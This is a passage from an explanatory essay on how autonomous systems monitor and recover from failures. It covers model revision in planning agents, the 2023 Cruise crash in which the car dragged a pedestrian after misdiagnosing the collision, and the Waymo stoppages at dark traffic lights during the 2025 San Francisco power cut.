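*EMPIRIC* (2026) lets an agent edit the program that predicts what its actions do. The agent states what it expects after each step. To allow for uncertainty, it samples possible states of the world and treats an expectation as unmet if it holds in fewer than half of them. If two blocks that should be glued together come apart when the robot lifts one, the agent can change its model of the glue or run an experiment.

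A revision can also make a good model worse. Suppose a gust of wind prevents the helicopter from lifting four crates, and the recovery procedure lowers the helicopter's assumed limit to three. The planner will no longer generate plans that involve lifting four, so the helicopter will never collect the evidence needed to correct the mistake. Experiments and revisable diagnoses reduce this risk, but they take time and lead to some repeated failures.

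### Failures the monitor has no words for

Revision starts only when the monitor can compare a fact with an observation and finds a discrepancy. In the experiments in *EvoPlan* (2026), the program that drives the robot could report only that a route was blocked or that there was no safe way past a person. After sending the robot along a route, the program recorded the action's listed effects as true without checking them. If the robot got stuck on a rug, the planner could go on as though it had arrived. Checking the robot's position would fix this, because the model already has a fact for where the robot is.

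Monitoring can detect other failures, but too late to prevent harm. The Linköping monitor can detect a falling crate within a fraction of a second, and the helicopter can then fetch another, but this can't protect someone standing underneath. Preventing that injury would require a pre-flight rule against flying over people.

The hardest failure to detect is an action that succeeds by every measure in the model. Suppose a helicopter delivers a crate to the right coordinates but sets it down on a tent that the model doesn't include. Even if the camera recorded the tent, the monitor has no condition to check against the image, so it raises no alarm and the model isn't updated. Someone on the ground would have to report the damage before the next delivery.

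## Driverless cars that misread an unexpected event

When the Linköping helicopter detected a failure, it could cancel its plan and hover while the planner made a new one. A driverless car has no equally safe way to wait. If it stops in a traffic lane, it may block an ambulance, and if it pulls over, it has to move through a situation that its software may have misread. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it. In December 2025, Waymo cars in the same city stopped at traffic lights that had lost power and waited for people to confirm that they could go.

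### Planning a few seconds ahead

A driverless car has a route for the whole trip, but it plans its exact path and speed only a few seconds ahead and replans several times a second. Each time, the software detects nearby objects, predicts where they will go and chooses a trajectory that avoids them. Other programs monitor the result. Cruise's cars had a "collision checker" that looked for imminent collisions, a system that detected collisions after they had happened, and monitors for faulty hardware and software.

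If something is wrong, the car can perform a prepared manoeuvre that ends in a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, this need not be the least risky option, only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault, a Cruise car would pull over, slow down gradually while steering out of an intersection, or stop quickly in its lane. The car can also contact a remote centre, where a person looks at the camera images and gives it guidance.

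### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) released the findings in a filing to a California regulator, after blacking out most of the description of its planning software.

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, which a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She got past the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

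| Time (seconds) | Event | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan imply a possible collision | Continued to accelerate |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Held its speed of about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Sped up slightly |
| −0.41 | The collision checker predicts a collision | No braking yet |
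| −0.25 | The software detects "occupied space" ahead | Began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph | Registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop | Stood still for 0.05 seconds |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Dragged the pedestrian |
| 5.8 | One wheel has turned out of step with the others | Began to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | Stayed there |

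The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and its predictions implied that the Nissan might hit her. But when it planned the car's trajectory, it checked only whether she or the Nissan would cross the car's path, so a collision between two other road users triggered no response. PLANEX similarly ignored any fact that the rest of its plan didn't need.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. At night, drivers typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard, and braking would have taken more than another second. But Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented it. A car that waited until then would have had to react instantly, while one that responded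 when the Nissan hit her would have had about 2.1 seconds to spare.

Koopman therefore argues that a collision in the next lane should count as a warning. He also objects that the car had earlier more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's traffic rules require drivers to take care and slow down for people in a crosswalk.

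### A correct alarm and a wrong diagnosis

The collision detection system registered the impact, then had to determine what the car had hit and on which side, because the response depended on both. The type of object caused no difficulty. The software had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person, but after a collision it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person.

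The system wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it. It used tracking data from just before the impact, when she was on the ground close to the bumper. The lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.

If the car had diagnosed a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. A side collision called for the less severe response of stopping in the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. The car would apparently have stayed where it was if either the diagnosis or the map had been correct.

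Instead, the car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip, which a fault monitor detected. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

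The fault monitor's alarm led to the right action even though the monitor had no representation of a pedestrian. The collision detector's alarm was also correct, but it led to harm because the two possible diagnoses called for different responses and the system chose the wrong one. On Deep Space 1, Livingstone handled similar uncertainty by recommending a remedy that suited either diagnosis. The equivalent here would have been for the car to remain stopped, which is necessary if someone is under it and usually tolerable if no one is.

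Remote staff could have made that decision, but the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until its software has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be under the car. He suspects that Cruise's designers favoured a quick pull-over partly because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

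### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company changed the collision detection system so that a car would remain stationary in the same situation. The recall did not cover the car's failure to react to the earlier collision.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such crashes happen at random, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. A single crash is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right, but even the lower rate would mean regular injuries in a fleet that drove hundreds of millions of miles a year.

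The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined a larger part of Cruise's record. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of these were collisions, and three caused injuries. The car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five. NHTSA then closed its investigation because Cruise had made the recall and no longer had any cars on public roads.

Cruise's handling of the crash caused much of the damage to the company. California suspended its driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing it of not disclosing that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly, the firm found, and it found no proof of intent to mislead. Cruise wrote to the regulators that its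 leaders "deeply regret our failures".

### Waiting for permission at dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars sometimes waited for a person's input before moving, as Koopman had wanted Cruise's to do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could usually do this alone, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

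The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending many more requests than normal, and the answers slowed down. Each car was designed to stay put until it got an answer, so some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

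Long delays can build up when cars request help slightly faster than operators can respond. Waymo has about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 were on duty and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. The queue would stay short at 130 requests a minute, but at 170 it would grow by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last in line would wait more than two minutes.

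A power cut affects every driverless car in the area, so many may need help at once, which seldom happens when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Waiting cars can also delay others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

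### How much the stopped cars mattered

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some sources, including the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as congestion. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, about 63.

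*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A third was in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't have caused every obstruction.

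Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Ending new rides does not clear the streets, because the cars still have to park or drive back to a depot. The event overwhelmed both the remote staff and the telephone line for emergency services, which were meant to help with stopped cars. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

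Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the stoppages an "operational management failure". This describes the backlog fairly, but the designers had also decided that a car would wait in the road if no answer came, which was safe only as long as few cars had to wait at once.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. If a car in a marked area mistakes a working red light for a dark one, a remote operator is less likely to get the chance to correct it.

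At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents but would not say by how much, and it did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Waymo had told the state regulator that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The city disagreed and asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans, test them with local agencies, and expand them as their fleets grow. A 2024 state law already required companies, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

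ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during that month's Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. The gridlock suggests that preparing for the last emergency is not enough. It doesn't show that the changes for dark traffic lights failed, because a holiday crowd is a different problem from a power cut.

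### The rest of the record

Neither incident is much evidence of how often driverless cars crash. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. KQED reports Waymo's claim that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone than human drivers do over the same distance. That figure does not count harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that likewise found lower risks of some kinds, along with disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

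A good average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

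More remote operators would have shortened the queue at the dark traffic lights, but they can help only when a car requests confirmation, which it does only if its software detects uncertainty. The Cruise car began to pull over without requesting confirmation, and a car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one may not request it either.
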